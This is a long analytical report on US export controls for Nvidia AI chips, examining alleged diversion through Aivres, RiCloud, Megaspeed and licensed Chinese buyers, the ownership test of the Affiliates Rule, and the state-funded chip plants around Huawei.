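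The accounts also differ on where the computers ended up. IANS writes that they were diverted from Southeast Asia to China. According to Asia Times, the Times found that they "ultimately served" Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Kommersant names two recipients in Malaysia, Megaspeed and Aolani, which sell cloud computing to Chinese companies. Alibaba can use servers that stay in Malaysia, so the Asia Times and Kommersant accounts can both be true even if no hardware was diverted to China. The claim that the hardware went to China needs separate evidence, such as shipping papers or serial numbers, and IANS gives none.

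### Which sales were lawful when Aivres made them?

One well-documented sale shows how each step can be legal. It involves Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, and INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the sale, which the Wall Street Journal traced in 2025.

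1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres in California. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so it needed no export licence.
2. Aivres sold 32 racks, holding 2,304 Blackwell chips, to Indosat. At the time, exporters did not need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, unless something about the buyer or its plans required one.
3. Indosat kept the racks in Jakarta and rented their computing power to INF Tech. US rules restricted the movement of chips and did not yet treat this kind of rental as an export.

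Lawyers called the arrangement completely legal, according to 3DTested's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Only the use of the chips went to China, although PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* describes the chips themselves as having made their way there. That use still matters for AI development because each chip has more than twice the processing performance of an H200, so the 32 racks together could train a model at the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about two months.

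The larger sales to Malaysia are harder to judge. Malaysia was not a restricted destination either, but the headquarters rule required a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent was in China. Whether a sale to Megaspeed or Aolani was legal therefore depends partly on who really owned the buyer. It also depends on whether Inspur was a purchaser or recipient in the deal, and on what Aivres knew about where the servers would go.

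Enforcement of the headquarters rule also became uncertain in May 2025, when the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. The rules on who could buy the chips then went largely unenforced, according to The Blaze's *America's most powerful AI superchips may be in China's hands*. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who helped design the Biden-era controls, said that Chinese companies had bought such chips in this period, "very likely at scale". New guidance in 2026 clarified that subsidiaries of companies from arms-embargoed countries need a licence, but it did not require anyone to return chips already bought. Nvidia's Blackwell servers began shipping in large numbers only around the start of 2025, so much of the $3 billion probably falls in this period of uncertain enforcement.

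Since 19 November 2026, a sale like Indosat's has needed a licence, because Indonesia is one of the five countries that a new Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule singles out. The rule exempts customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round the controls on physical shipments. All the exports in the Times's figures took place before the licence requirement began.

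Deutscher cites a CNBC report that, soon after the announcement, companies put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia processors up for sale, including thousands of B300s, a high-end Blackwell model. The sellers had apparently intended the processors for data centres with Chinese customers. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, though it was unclear for how long.

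The US government has not accused Aivres of wrongdoing, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips to two Chinese-owned* (2026). Four federal officials told the Times that officials had begun looking into the company's business, but they did not make clear how far the inquiry had got. The strongest evidence against Aivres would be a contract or internal message showing that Inspur placed an order through it. Shared staff and a common owner are reasons to look for such a document, but by themselves they do not prove that Inspur placed an order.

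### The Affiliates Rule and how it counts ownership

BIS tried to close the gap on 30 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. Under the rule, a foreign company that isn't blacklisted itself faces the same restrictions as its blacklisted owners if they hold 50% or more of it, directly or through other companies. The Treasury has long used a similar test for its sanctions. For example, the rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker wholly owned by the blacklisted Chinese company Wingtech, without BIS having to name Nexperia.

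The rule also shifted the burden of finding out who owns a customer onto exporters. Before it, an exporter that searched for a customer's name and found no listing could usually go ahead if there were no other warning signs. Under the rule, an exporter that knows a customer has a listed owner must work out the size of the owner's stake, and must apply for a licence if it cannot. A listed owner's stake of less than half is a warning sign that calls for further checks.

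The ownership test applies one level at a time. Suppose a listed parent owns 60% of company B, and B owns 50% of company C. B is covered because the parent owns at least half of it, and the rule then treats B like a listed company. C is covered because B owns half of it, even though the parent's economic share of C is only 30% (0.60 × 0.50).

If the parent instead owns 33% of B, and B owns all of C, the parent's economic share of C is 33%, slightly more than in the first example. But B is below the threshold, so the rule covers neither B nor C. This is true even if the parent picks B's board in practice, as a shareholder with a third of the shares often can when thousands of small investors own the rest.

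| Ownership | Listed owners' economic share of the last company | Does the rule cover the last company? |
|---|---|---|
| Parent owns 60% of B; B owns 50% of C | 30% | Yes |
| Parent owns 50% of B; B owns 50% of C; C owns 50% of D | 12.5% | Yes |
| Two listed companies own 30% and 25% of B | 55% | Yes |
| Parent owns 33% of B; B owns all of C | 33% | No |
| Parent owns 49% of B; B owns all of C | 49% | No |

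An exporter can apply a fixed ownership threshold using only a share register and simple arithmetic. A test of actual control would catch more companies, but it would require the exporter to judge board politics and private agreements inside a foreign firm. However, a blacklisted company can get around the threshold by selling just over half of a subsidiary to a friendly investor and continuing to run it.

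The rule is also poorly suited to state ownership. It applies to companies through the shares that listed companies hold in them, but the government bodies that own Chinese state companies are generally not on the list. If a province owns all of two server makers and BIS has listed only one, the rule does not cover the other, because the listed company owns none of it. The same officials can still appoint the management of both.

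The Inspur case resembles the example with the 33% stake. According to PC Gamer, the Journal reported that Inspur owned one-third of Aivres's parent. If Inspur Group were the only listed company, that stake would be too small for Aivres to meet the ownership test. But the stake matches the group's holding in Inspur Electronic Information Industry, one of the six subsidiaries that BIS listed in March 2025. If that subsidiary is Aivres's parent and owns at least half of it, Aivres meets the test. 3DTested notes that Aivres does not publish its ownership structure, so an outsider cannot confirm this from the company's own statements.

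On the same assumptions, Shandong owns 39% of Inspur Group, which owns one-third of the server maker, so the state's economic share of the server maker is only about 13%. Its share of Aivres is the same if the server maker owns all of Aivres. The province has more influence than the 13% suggests, since the server maker names the provincial regulator as its controller in its own filings. Aivres is therefore probably tied to both a listed firm and the Chinese state, but neither tie shows that the state ordered its exports.

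Even if the rule had been in force, it would probably have done little to stop Aivres. The Entity List covers foreign persons, and Aivres is an American company buying inside the United States. When Aivres exports a server, the listing rules apply to the purchaser, the recipients and the final user, but Aivres is the seller. The rule would matter much more for an Inspur subsidiary in Singapore that ordered the same server from California.

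### Why the rule is not in force

The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended it for a year on 10 November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea. Shortly before the suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, BIS extended it to 10 January 2027. In its notice, BIS gave no policy reason for the extension. It said it had not yet considered the public comments on the original rule and would do so in later rulemakings, so the final version may differ from the 2025 text.

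The timing suggests that the American extension is tied to trade negotiations. On the day the American suspension was due to expire, China's commerce ministry announced that it too would extend a suspension by two months, in its case of a ban on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson saying the Chinese extension is part of carrying out what the two countries agreed in their eighth round of trade talks. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the American extension as part of the same truce.

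In early December 2026, an exporter may still sell to an unlisted subsidiary of a listed company if no other control applies. If BIS does nothing more, the 50% test takes effect again in January, so a company signing a contract now for spring delivery would be wise to trace its customer's owners.

The suspension of the Affiliates Rule does not affect every sale of AI chips. Selling a Blackwell chip to a subsidiary in Beijing requires a licence because of the chip and the destination, whoever owns the subsidiary. The rule matters most for weaker chips and ordinary servers, which an unlisted civilian buyer can often get without a licence, and in countries where the other controls do not apply.

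### RiCloud AI

The other company in the CBS investigation, RiCloud AI of San Jose, has no reported tie to a blacklisted firm. It belongs to Yuxing InfoTech Investment Holdings, based in Shenzhen. RiCloud is one of Nvidia's "preferred" partners, which gives it access to advanced chips, software and technical support. Kommersant reports that US authorities have not accused RiCloud or Yuxing of wrongdoing.

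The evidence connecting Yuxing to the Chinese state consists of two people's backgrounds. Deutscher writes that its chief executive reportedly has a degree from a university run by China's military, and that its chair used to work at a Chinese technology company that came under national security scrutiny in Australia. These facts might justify a closer look, but they do not show that a government body owns shares in Yuxing, controls it or has ever asked it to buy anything. The documented tie to China is through an owner based there.

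RiCloud's purchases in California, like Aivres's, are lawful because a domestic sale is not an export. Chinese ownership matters when RiCloud sends a server abroad. If it keeps ownership and puts the server in a foreign data centre, the headquarters rule may require a licence, because its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. The exception for American customers in the November 2026 rule would not apply, since it depends on where the parent is headquartered. If RiCloud instead rents out a server that stays in the United States, it exports no hardware.

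RiCloud recently agreed to lease Nvidia-powered servers worth $120 million to a Taiwanese whisky company that made a profit of $609,000 last year. At that rate, the company would need almost 200 years of profits to pay for the lease. It could still be a real customer if it has borrowed the money or plans to pay by renting out the computing power. In that case, it matters who the whisky company's own customers will be, and RiCloud's share register would not list them.

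### Licensed buyers with empty offices

Aivres and RiCloud could buy chips in California without asking BIS for permission. Two companies in China went through the licensing system and got approval to handle H200s, although reporters who visited their addresses found little sign of a business.

The first was Maginfra. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that Maginfra's office appeared unused and that analysts linked the company to Inspur. The second was New Matrix, a 17-month-old company that BIS had approved to assemble H200s into servers. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), New Matrix's address in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing was an unlit shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not list the company, and the park's management had no record of it.

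An empty office is weak evidence on its own. Chinese companies often register at one address and work at another, and a young company may not have moved in yet. But assembling AI servers takes a workshop, staff and a lot of electricity, so New Matrix needs premises somewhere to do what its approval allows. H200 licence conditions also require an account of the buyer's physical security. Comparing the site described in the application with the one reporters visited would be useful.

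The names of two of New Matrix's main owners also appear in filings by businesses linked to the Chinese private equity firm Wise Road and its founder. BIS listed Wise Road in 2024, saying it had helped the Chinese government's efforts to acquire foreign chipmaking capacity. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

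The people who appear in both sets of records are evidence that New Matrix is tied to Wise Road, a listed firm, but they do not show that Wise Road owns it. Any tie to the state is less direct, since it depends on what BIS alleges about Wise Road. If the analysts are right about Inspur, Maginfra is also connected to a listed firm, one with a state controller, but that connection is based on their judgment rather than a published shareholding. The Times also found that two other approved companies, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, have ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers. Those ties do not establish a state shareholder either, because a military supplier can be private.

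The Affiliates Rule might not have covered New Matrix even if it had been in force, because appearing in the same company records as Wise Road does not count towards the 50% ownership threshold. But BIS did not need the rule to refuse the export. Anyone sending an H200 to Beijing must have a licence, and BIS can refuse one because of a 10% shareholder, an unexplained address or any other doubt about the buyer. It is unclear whether the law covered the Aivres transaction, but it plainly covered New Matrix's, where the question is how well officials checked the application.

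Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times that she had "a ton of concerns" about the due diligence of both the Commerce Department and Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Under Secretary Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Haste would make officials more likely to miss a company's tie to a blacklisted firm, but it does not show that they missed one in these two cases.

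BIS told the Times that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It pointed to $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and more than 90 new enforcement officers in 2026. These figures do not show what BIS knew about New Matrix when it approved the company. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, said that it would be senseless for China's armed forces to rely on American technology, and that Beijing has held back H200 imports to favour domestic chips. Given the import limits, an approval does not show that chips were delivered, but the limits have no bearing on who owns the approved companies.

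## What do the records show about Megaspeed?

Singapore-based Megaspeed International is one of the two reported recipients of Aivres's servers in Malaysia. It began as a subsidiary of a Chinese game company that reportedly had state shareholders. In about two years, it grew from an almost empty company into one of Southeast Asia's largest buyers of Nvidia hardware. BIS put it on the Entity List in November 2026. Neither the United States nor Singapore has publicly found that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and the public evidence does not show that any Chinese state body owned shares in it when it bought its chips.

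### A game company's subsidiary changes hands

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Its parent was 7Road, a Chinese games and cloud computing company whose holding company listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2018. 7Road split off the Singapore operation and renamed it Megaspeed in 2023, according to the New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025).

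The split later mattered legally because, under the headquarters rule, a Chinese company's subsidiary would have needed a licence for the chips Megaspeed went on to buy, even to install them in Malaysia. Nvidia's compliance staff decided that Megaspeed was a Singaporean company, so the rule did not apply.

Thairath Online dates the split to five months after the first US chip controls, or about March 2023. That timing does not fit well with an attempt to get around the controls, because BIS did not add the headquarters rule until October 2023. Before then, 7Road could probably have used its Singapore unit to buy advanced chips for Malaysia without a licence. It may have given up the unit because it expected the rules to tighten, or for ordinary business reasons.

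Corporate documents show that Megaspeed's new owner was a shell company belonging to James Tan, a Singaporean based in Shanghai who is also Megaspeed's registered director. The New York Times does not name the shell, but it is probably Swiftdata, a Singapore company that BIS later listed alongside Megaspeed. Reporters traced the shell's address to an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach Tan. A human resources manager at Megaspeed's office said that Tan was never there, most of the directors lived in China, and most of the clients were Chinese.

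Megaspeed's assets grew from $75 in 2022 to nearly $3 billion in 2024, according to Singapore government records reported by Hong Kong media and cited in *Megaspeed's megafast money* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026). The New York Times could not establish where the money for the chips came from. Customers who paid in advance are one possible source. Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips* (2026) describes Megaspeed as reportedly backed by Alibaba, and Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) refers to billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals. A cloud company can use such a payment to buy the chips that the customer will rent. If Megaspeed did this, much of its money came from a privately controlled company with a commercial reason to pay. Contracts and bank records would show whether Megaspeed was funded this way.

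### Why the totals range from $2 billion to $4.6 billion

The published totals count different importers over different periods. The lower total covers only Speedmatrix, a subsidiary Megaspeed set up in Malaysia in early 2024. The New York Times used Malaysian records from the trade-data platform ImportGenius to count more than 200 shipments to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025, most of them from Aivres. These shipments averaged almost $10 million each, compared with $268,000 for the shipments that C4ADS traced to Hong Kong and mainland China.

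The higher total, from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, covers all of Megaspeed. It includes around 136,000 units at an average of about $34,000 each. That is roughly the price of one advanced chip, so "units" probably means chips rather than servers.

| Total | Period | Importer | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly $2 billion | June 2024 to June 2025 | Speedmatrix | The New York Times |
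| At least $4.6 billion | 2023 to November 2025 | Megaspeed as a whole | Thairath Online |
| $4.6 billion | 2022 to 2025 | Megaspeed as a whole | C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and the New York Times |
| Over $4 billion | Not given | Megaspeed as a whole | Business Today |

Starting in 2022 rather than 2023 makes little difference, since a company with $75 would not have been importing AI servers. Deliveries after June 2025 also explain little of the remaining $2.6 billion, because trade records indicate that the shipments had stopped by late July. In a joint statement in November, the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025.

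Most of the difference therefore probably went to other importers in the group, including some in Indonesia. The mix of chips supports this. More than half of the 136,000 units were Blackwell chips, which would cost at least $2.8 billion at publicly estimated rack prices. Speedmatrix could not have imported that many, because it received only about $1 billion of hardware after its first three months, and Blackwell servers were not shipping in large numbers before then.

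In June 2024 Aivres sent Speedmatrix $25.4 million worth of servers containing H800s, which Nvidia had designed for China with slower links between chips. The shipment is unusual because a buyer in Malaysia had no legal need to accept slower links. Aivres may have been clearing stock that export rules barred from China after October 2023, perhaps at a discount. Or a Chinese customer may have wanted chips that its engineers already knew. The shipping record fits both explanations.

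### Are the chips still in Southeast Asia?

In September 2024 a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre in Malaysia and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes, three people familiar with the inspection told the New York Times. This was suspicious because a company can show boxed servers to an inspector and then ship them elsewhere. But Speedmatrix had begun receiving shipments less than three months earlier, and a new data centre that has just received hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment will have some of it in boxes. US officials suspected some chips had gone on to China, but the same people said they had no conclusive evidence.

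A second reason for suspicion is a December 2025 Bloomberg report, as summarized by Crypto News Navigator, that Megaspeed had imported far more hardware than it was visibly using. Imports and use can be compared because running that much hardware requires large buildings and grid connections, which leave records. An eight-chip server of the H100's generation draws about 10 kilowatts and a rack of 72 Blackwell chips about 130, so 136,000 chips divided evenly between the two types would need roughly 200 megawatts before cooling.

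Nvidia said in October 2025 that its employees had just visited Megaspeed, found no evidence of diversion, and seen "a small commercial cloud". That description is hard to reconcile with $2 billion of hardware, let alone $4.6 billion. However, a gap between imports and known use does not show where the rest of the chips are. They could be in a warehouse, in racks awaiting power, or in a data centre that outside investigators missed.

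There is one lead to a possible site in China. Crypto News Navigator reports that a Mandarin investor presentation Megaspeed circulated in 2024 mentioned a large cluster of Nvidia chips built "in a specific area", without naming the place. Investigators then found a Chinese company that used the same branding and had advertised jobs working on restricted Nvidia chips near a Shanghai site. The advertisements are evidence that the Chinese company had such chips or expected to get them. To connect any such chips to Megaspeed, an investigator would need evidence that the two companies had common owners, or serial numbers from Shanghai that matched Speedmatrix's imports.

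Megaspeed's Chinese customers also had little need to smuggle chips. Thairath Online names Alibaba as one of Megaspeed's main clients. When these purchases took place, US rules generally let Chinese companies rent chips that stayed outside China, so a customer could use a Blackwell chip in Malaysia over a network without the risk of moving it across a border. This argument is weaker for customers that wanted to control the hardware themselves or that no foreign cloud company would accept.

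Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a statement dated 23 December 2025, quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it accused Bloomberg of "misleading information and incorrect insinuations" and said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected its sites over six months and confirmed there was no evidence of violations. Nvidia has said that the diversion claims were investigated and "debunked", and the Malaysian ministry said it had no clear evidence of a violation. The American record does not support Megaspeed's account of BIS, since the Justice Department took over a criminal investigation after BIS's June 2025 check and that investigation is still open.

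### Following the state's shares

The case for a state tie rests largely on one sentence in the New York Times: "The owners of 7Road include the Chinese central government and several local governments." The article does not name the government bodies or give the size or dates of their stakes. Its reporters used records from the corporate data companies WireScreen and Sayari, along with analysis by C4ADS. C4ADS's own report is therefore not an entirely independent second source on Megaspeed's owners.

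| Step | Public evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| State bodies owned shares in 7Road | A statement in the New York Times, based on corporate records | The names of the bodies, their percentages and the dates |
| 7Road owned the Singapore company | The company's former name and press accounts of the 2023 split | Whether 7Road owned all of it |
| State bodies kept a stake after the split | None; the registered owner is Tan, through a shell company | Any private agreement, and who paid 7Road for the company |
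| A state body paid for or ordered the chips | None | Contracts, bank records or testimony |

The missing percentages matter because the newspaper's sentence could describe either a small indirect stake or control. Suppose a city fund supplied 30% of the money in an investment partnership that owned 20% of 7Road. A database that traces owners through every layer would correctly list the city among 7Road's owners. But the city's economic share would be only 6%, and it would probably have no vote at 7Road, because a partnership's manager normally votes its shares. The newspaper's sentence would also be true if the city held 51% directly, which would give it control of 7Road.

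Hong Kong requires listed companies to disclose shareholders with 5% or more, so 7Road's annual report for 2022 should list anyone who held that much shortly before the split. It might not show smaller holdings or the investors behind a partnership.

Even a controlling state stake in 7Road would not establish that the state owned Megaspeed when Speedmatrix's shipments began in June 2024, about fifteen months after the split. According to the ownership register, 7Road's shareholders by then had no votes in Megaspeed and no claim on its profits. A state body could have kept an interest only through an unregistered arrangement, such as an agreement that Tan would hold the shares for somebody else.

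The register may not show everyone who controlled Megaspeed. The company's paperwork named Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, as managing director for only its first eight months. Yet Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs describes her as chief executive, chairperson and "one of the key controllers" during its investigation, which began in 2025. Singapore's police concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. If the paperwork did not show that she helped control the company, it could also have omitted others who did.

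Before running Megaspeed, Huang was executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road and had links to state-backed companies, according to the New York Times. A former employer's biography of her says she had also worked as a reporter for Chinese state media, but the newspaper could not confirm this. Her career helps explain how she might have come to run Megaspeed, but her earlier job at a fund with state ties does not give the state shares in Megaspeed or control over it.

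### Which description is accurate?

Four days after the New York Times published its investigation, Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the commerce secretary asking for an inquiry. His letter (Senator Cotton's office, 2025) calls 7Road a "Chinese government-owned cloud company" but does not describe Megaspeed itself as government-owned. It cites only the Times report for its account of Megaspeed. The Times had reported that 7Road's owners included government bodies, which could be true even if the state held only 1% of the shares. "Government-owned" implies that the state holds most or all of them. The letter therefore claims more than the Times reported, although it may still be correct about 7Road.

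Tom's Hardware conflates the Singapore subsidiary with its parent when it calls Megaspeed the former 7Road International, "a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state". CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* refers to questions about whether Megaspeed is "a front for the Chinese government". Calling it a front implies that the government directs the company as well as owns it. Vacant offices are poor evidence of state direction or ownership, and better evidence that the business was run from somewhere else.

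C4ADS writes that Megaspeed's ultimate beneficial owners "may have ties" to the People's Republic of China. The wording is suitably cautious but vague, because a tie to China can be a home in Shanghai, a Chinese business partner or a government shareholder. Tan's residence would count as a tie of the first kind without involving the state.

Nvidia says that a company headquartered outside China "wholly owned and operated" Megaspeed, and that there were "no China shareholders". "Wholly owned" matches the corporate documents if Nvidia meant Tan's company in Singapore. "Operated" is harder to accept, because a director was based in Shanghai, colleagues mostly lived in China, and the Singaporean authorities describe a key controller as a Hong Kong resident. Nvidia was describing registered ownership, but the headquarters rule depends on where the ultimate parent is really based.

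*The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed* (Ganguly, TIME, 2026) reports that corporate records connect Megaspeed to "historical Chinese state investment". This is the best wording because "investment" does not imply a majority stake and "historical" places the state's involvement in the past. On the public evidence, Megaspeed is a former subsidiary of a state-invested company. No published document shows that the state owns or controls it.

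### What the Singaporean inquiry found

Singapore's police and customs service began investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, they suspected false declarations in the purchase of servers. Companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia, without selling them in Singapore. Police wanted to know whether anyone had then moved the servers from Malaysia to an undeclared destination.

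On 24 June 2025 BIS officials checked Megaspeed in Singapore with Huang present. Singaporean police interviewed her the same day and took her passport to stop her leaving during the inquiry. Singapore calls the check a voluntary post-shipment verification, meaning a visit to confirm that exported goods are where they should be. The US Departments of Commerce and Justice call it an enforcement action.

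In February 2026 the police concluded that there was insufficient evidence that Huang had committed any offence over the possible false declarations. They gave her a stern warning, which is not a conviction, for the inaccurate information about her role. They returned her passport on 26 February and barred her from coming back, and she left the same day.

The conclusion covers one person and one group of offences. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. The conclusion also does not establish that the declarations were true. Police needed records from the countries where the servers came from and ended up, and the ministry complains that Super Micro and US authorities provided little of the information it requested about the company. Without those records, police could have found too little evidence even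 if someone had diverted the servers.

### What the American inquiry and the listing established

On 16 November 2026 the Departments of Commerce and Justice took the unusual step of describing an open investigation. They said Commerce began it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month. After the June check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

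The statement announces no charges and gives no number of diverted chips. In it, the departments promise to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred", which leaves open whether there was any. They also say they have charged seventeen people in six other semiconductor smuggling investigations, but those cases are not evidence against Megaspeed.

In October 2025, four months after adding Megaspeed to its no-sell list, Nvidia confirmed to the New York Times that Megaspeed had placed no new orders for months, but did not explain why. The listing does not prove that Nvidia believed Megaspeed had diverted chips, because a supplier may stop selling as a precaution once investigators ask for its records. But it shows that Nvidia was treating Megaspeed more warily than its public statements suggested.

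How the investigation moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department is disputed. 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, summarises a New York Times report that Commerce halted its inquiry in 2025 and handed it over after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and said that senior Commerce officials had agreed to this. Commerce officials replied that those senior officials had not interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia. According to the joint statement, the transfer was an ordinary result of the June check.

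A week after that statement, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) gives their names:

- Megaspeed International, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore;
- Speedmatrix, MSFusion and PT Megaspeed International in Malaysia;
- Megaspeed (Thailand) in Thailand.

The rule lists "7Road International" as an alias for the Singaporean and Thai Megaspeed companies. The alias confirms Megaspeed's past name but does not show that 7Road or the Chinese state still owns the company.

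BIS's stated reason is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users or uses. This wording covers companies that have not yet diverted anything. In the rule, BIS does not state which chips were diverted, when, or to whom, and does not claim to have proved that any were. The standard of evidence BIS must meet is much lower than a criminal court's.

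BIS will, by default, refuse licences to supply any of the seven. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the listing, which *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (Revell, 2026) describes as barring the company from American semiconductors. The listing gives Nvidia's decision legal force and also covers other suppliers and less advanced goods, such as ordinary servers and spare parts.

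*Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed and "six related firms" were listed, but Apex's relationship with the others is unclear. Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown* identifies Apex as a subsidiary of Alibaba, a tie the rule does not mention. According to Bot Mutiny, Alibaba responded that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would use all legal means to protect its rights and reputation. If Apex was a Megaspeed customer, both companies could appear in the same rule without sharing an owner.

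The day after BIS filed the rule, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the Megaspeed inquiry was continuing and that Singapore did not want companies to use the country "as a conduit" around American export controls. Megaspeed had said a week before the listing that it had hired outside lawyers to conduct an internal investigation, and it again denied breaking the law.

### The intelligence allegations

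In autumn 2026 the New York Times reported that US intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. According to China Money Network, US surveillance of her as part of the chip inquiry had revealed her close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). The agencies have not published their evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether it consists of intercepted messages, an informant's account or an inference from her contacts.

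The allegation remains unproved. China's embassy called it a groundless smear. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that national security or its own secrets had been compromised. 黃 reported in mid-November that the US Justice Department had not determined whether Huang was a Chinese intelligence agent, and Singapore never investigated her for espionage. Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025 and now has no role there. Reuters could not reach her for comment, according to The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026).

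On 8 December the New York Times extended the allegation to other people at the company. According to *US Intelligence Finds More Spy Contacts at Nvidia's Buyer* (Shalev, 2026), the newspaper reported that several current and former executives had kept in contact with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. American officials suspect some of them of being its assets. The report does not name them, which makes the claim difficult for Megaspeed or independent reporters to test.

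Six days earlier, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had told the House of Representatives that inspections showed Megaspeed to be a real cloud business. Lawmakers said his testimony left "more questions" about how Jensen Huang ran Nvidia, according to *Nvidia Megaspeed executives kept in touch with China's spy agency* (Stanciuc, 2026). Teter's statement and the new allegation could both be true, because a company can rent computing to paying customers while some of its executives talk to an intelligence agency.

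If true, the allegation would be stronger evidence of a current state tie than any known shareholding. An executive who reported on Nvidia's plans would be helping the state gather information, but to show that the state directed the chip purchases, investigators would need evidence that the ministry asked Megaspeed to buy particular hardware, paid for it or decided where it went. The headline of Sexton (2026), *Megaspeed Kept in Contact With Chinese Spies; Diverted Chips to China*, presents both the contacts and the diversion as fact, but neither the joint statement nor the listing rule contains a finding on either.

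Megaspeed's rapid growth is evidence against a carefully planned intelligence operation. Tatlow and Feng call the finances "really bad tradecraft" for a sting, since a company that goes from $75 to nearly $3 billion in two years is bound to attract attention. An agency trying to acquire chips quietly would have done better to spread the orders among many small buyers. But an agency could have approached the executives after Megaspeed was already buying from Nvidia, without having planned the business itself.

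## What do patents and staff moves reveal about the state-funded chipmakers around Huawei?

Huawei sells its own AI processors, the Ascend series, so it needs chipmaking capacity more than it needs Nvidia's chips. BIS has kept it on the Entity List since 2019. Since then, a group of new companies has emerged to run chip plants or build chipmaking machines, and city governments own many of them. Company registers document their state funding unusually well. The evidence that they work for Huawei is weaker and comes from patents, employees' career histories and building sites.

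### Why a blacklisted designer needs a factory, tools and memory

Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips, and a contract manufacturer, or foundry, makes them. TSMC made Huawei's best chips until 2020, when the United States extended its controls to foreign chips made for Huawei with American equipment. In 2023 Huawei returned to the 5G phone market with the Mate 60 Pro. HiSilicon designed the phone's main chip, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, made it, according to CSIS's *Chip race China gives Huawei steering wheel*.

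SMIC is on the Entity List too, and it has many other customers. A new advanced factory would need hundreds of machines, and most of the best ones come from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, and two South Korean companies and one American company dominate that market.

Unlike Huawei, a newly founded company does not start out on the US Entity List. Until October 2022 it could buy most American chipmaking tools without a licence, and it can still buy many of them for a factory that makes only older kinds of chip. The sale is illegal if the toolmaker knows the machines are for Huawei. The factory also needs a US licence to supply Huawei with chips made on American machines. Enforcing either rule depends on someone outside the factory finding out that it works for Huawei.

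The Affiliates Rule would be little help, because the registered owners of most of these factories are city governments, not Huawei.

### The industry association's warning

In August 2023 a presentation by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, reached Bloomberg. *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions* (Wood, 2023) says the association had prepared it for its members. In it, the association alleged that Huawei already had at least two plants and was building at least three more, with about $30 billion from the governments in Beijing and Shenzhen. According to Mobile World Live, the association also claimed that Huawei hid its role by registering the plants under other companies' names.

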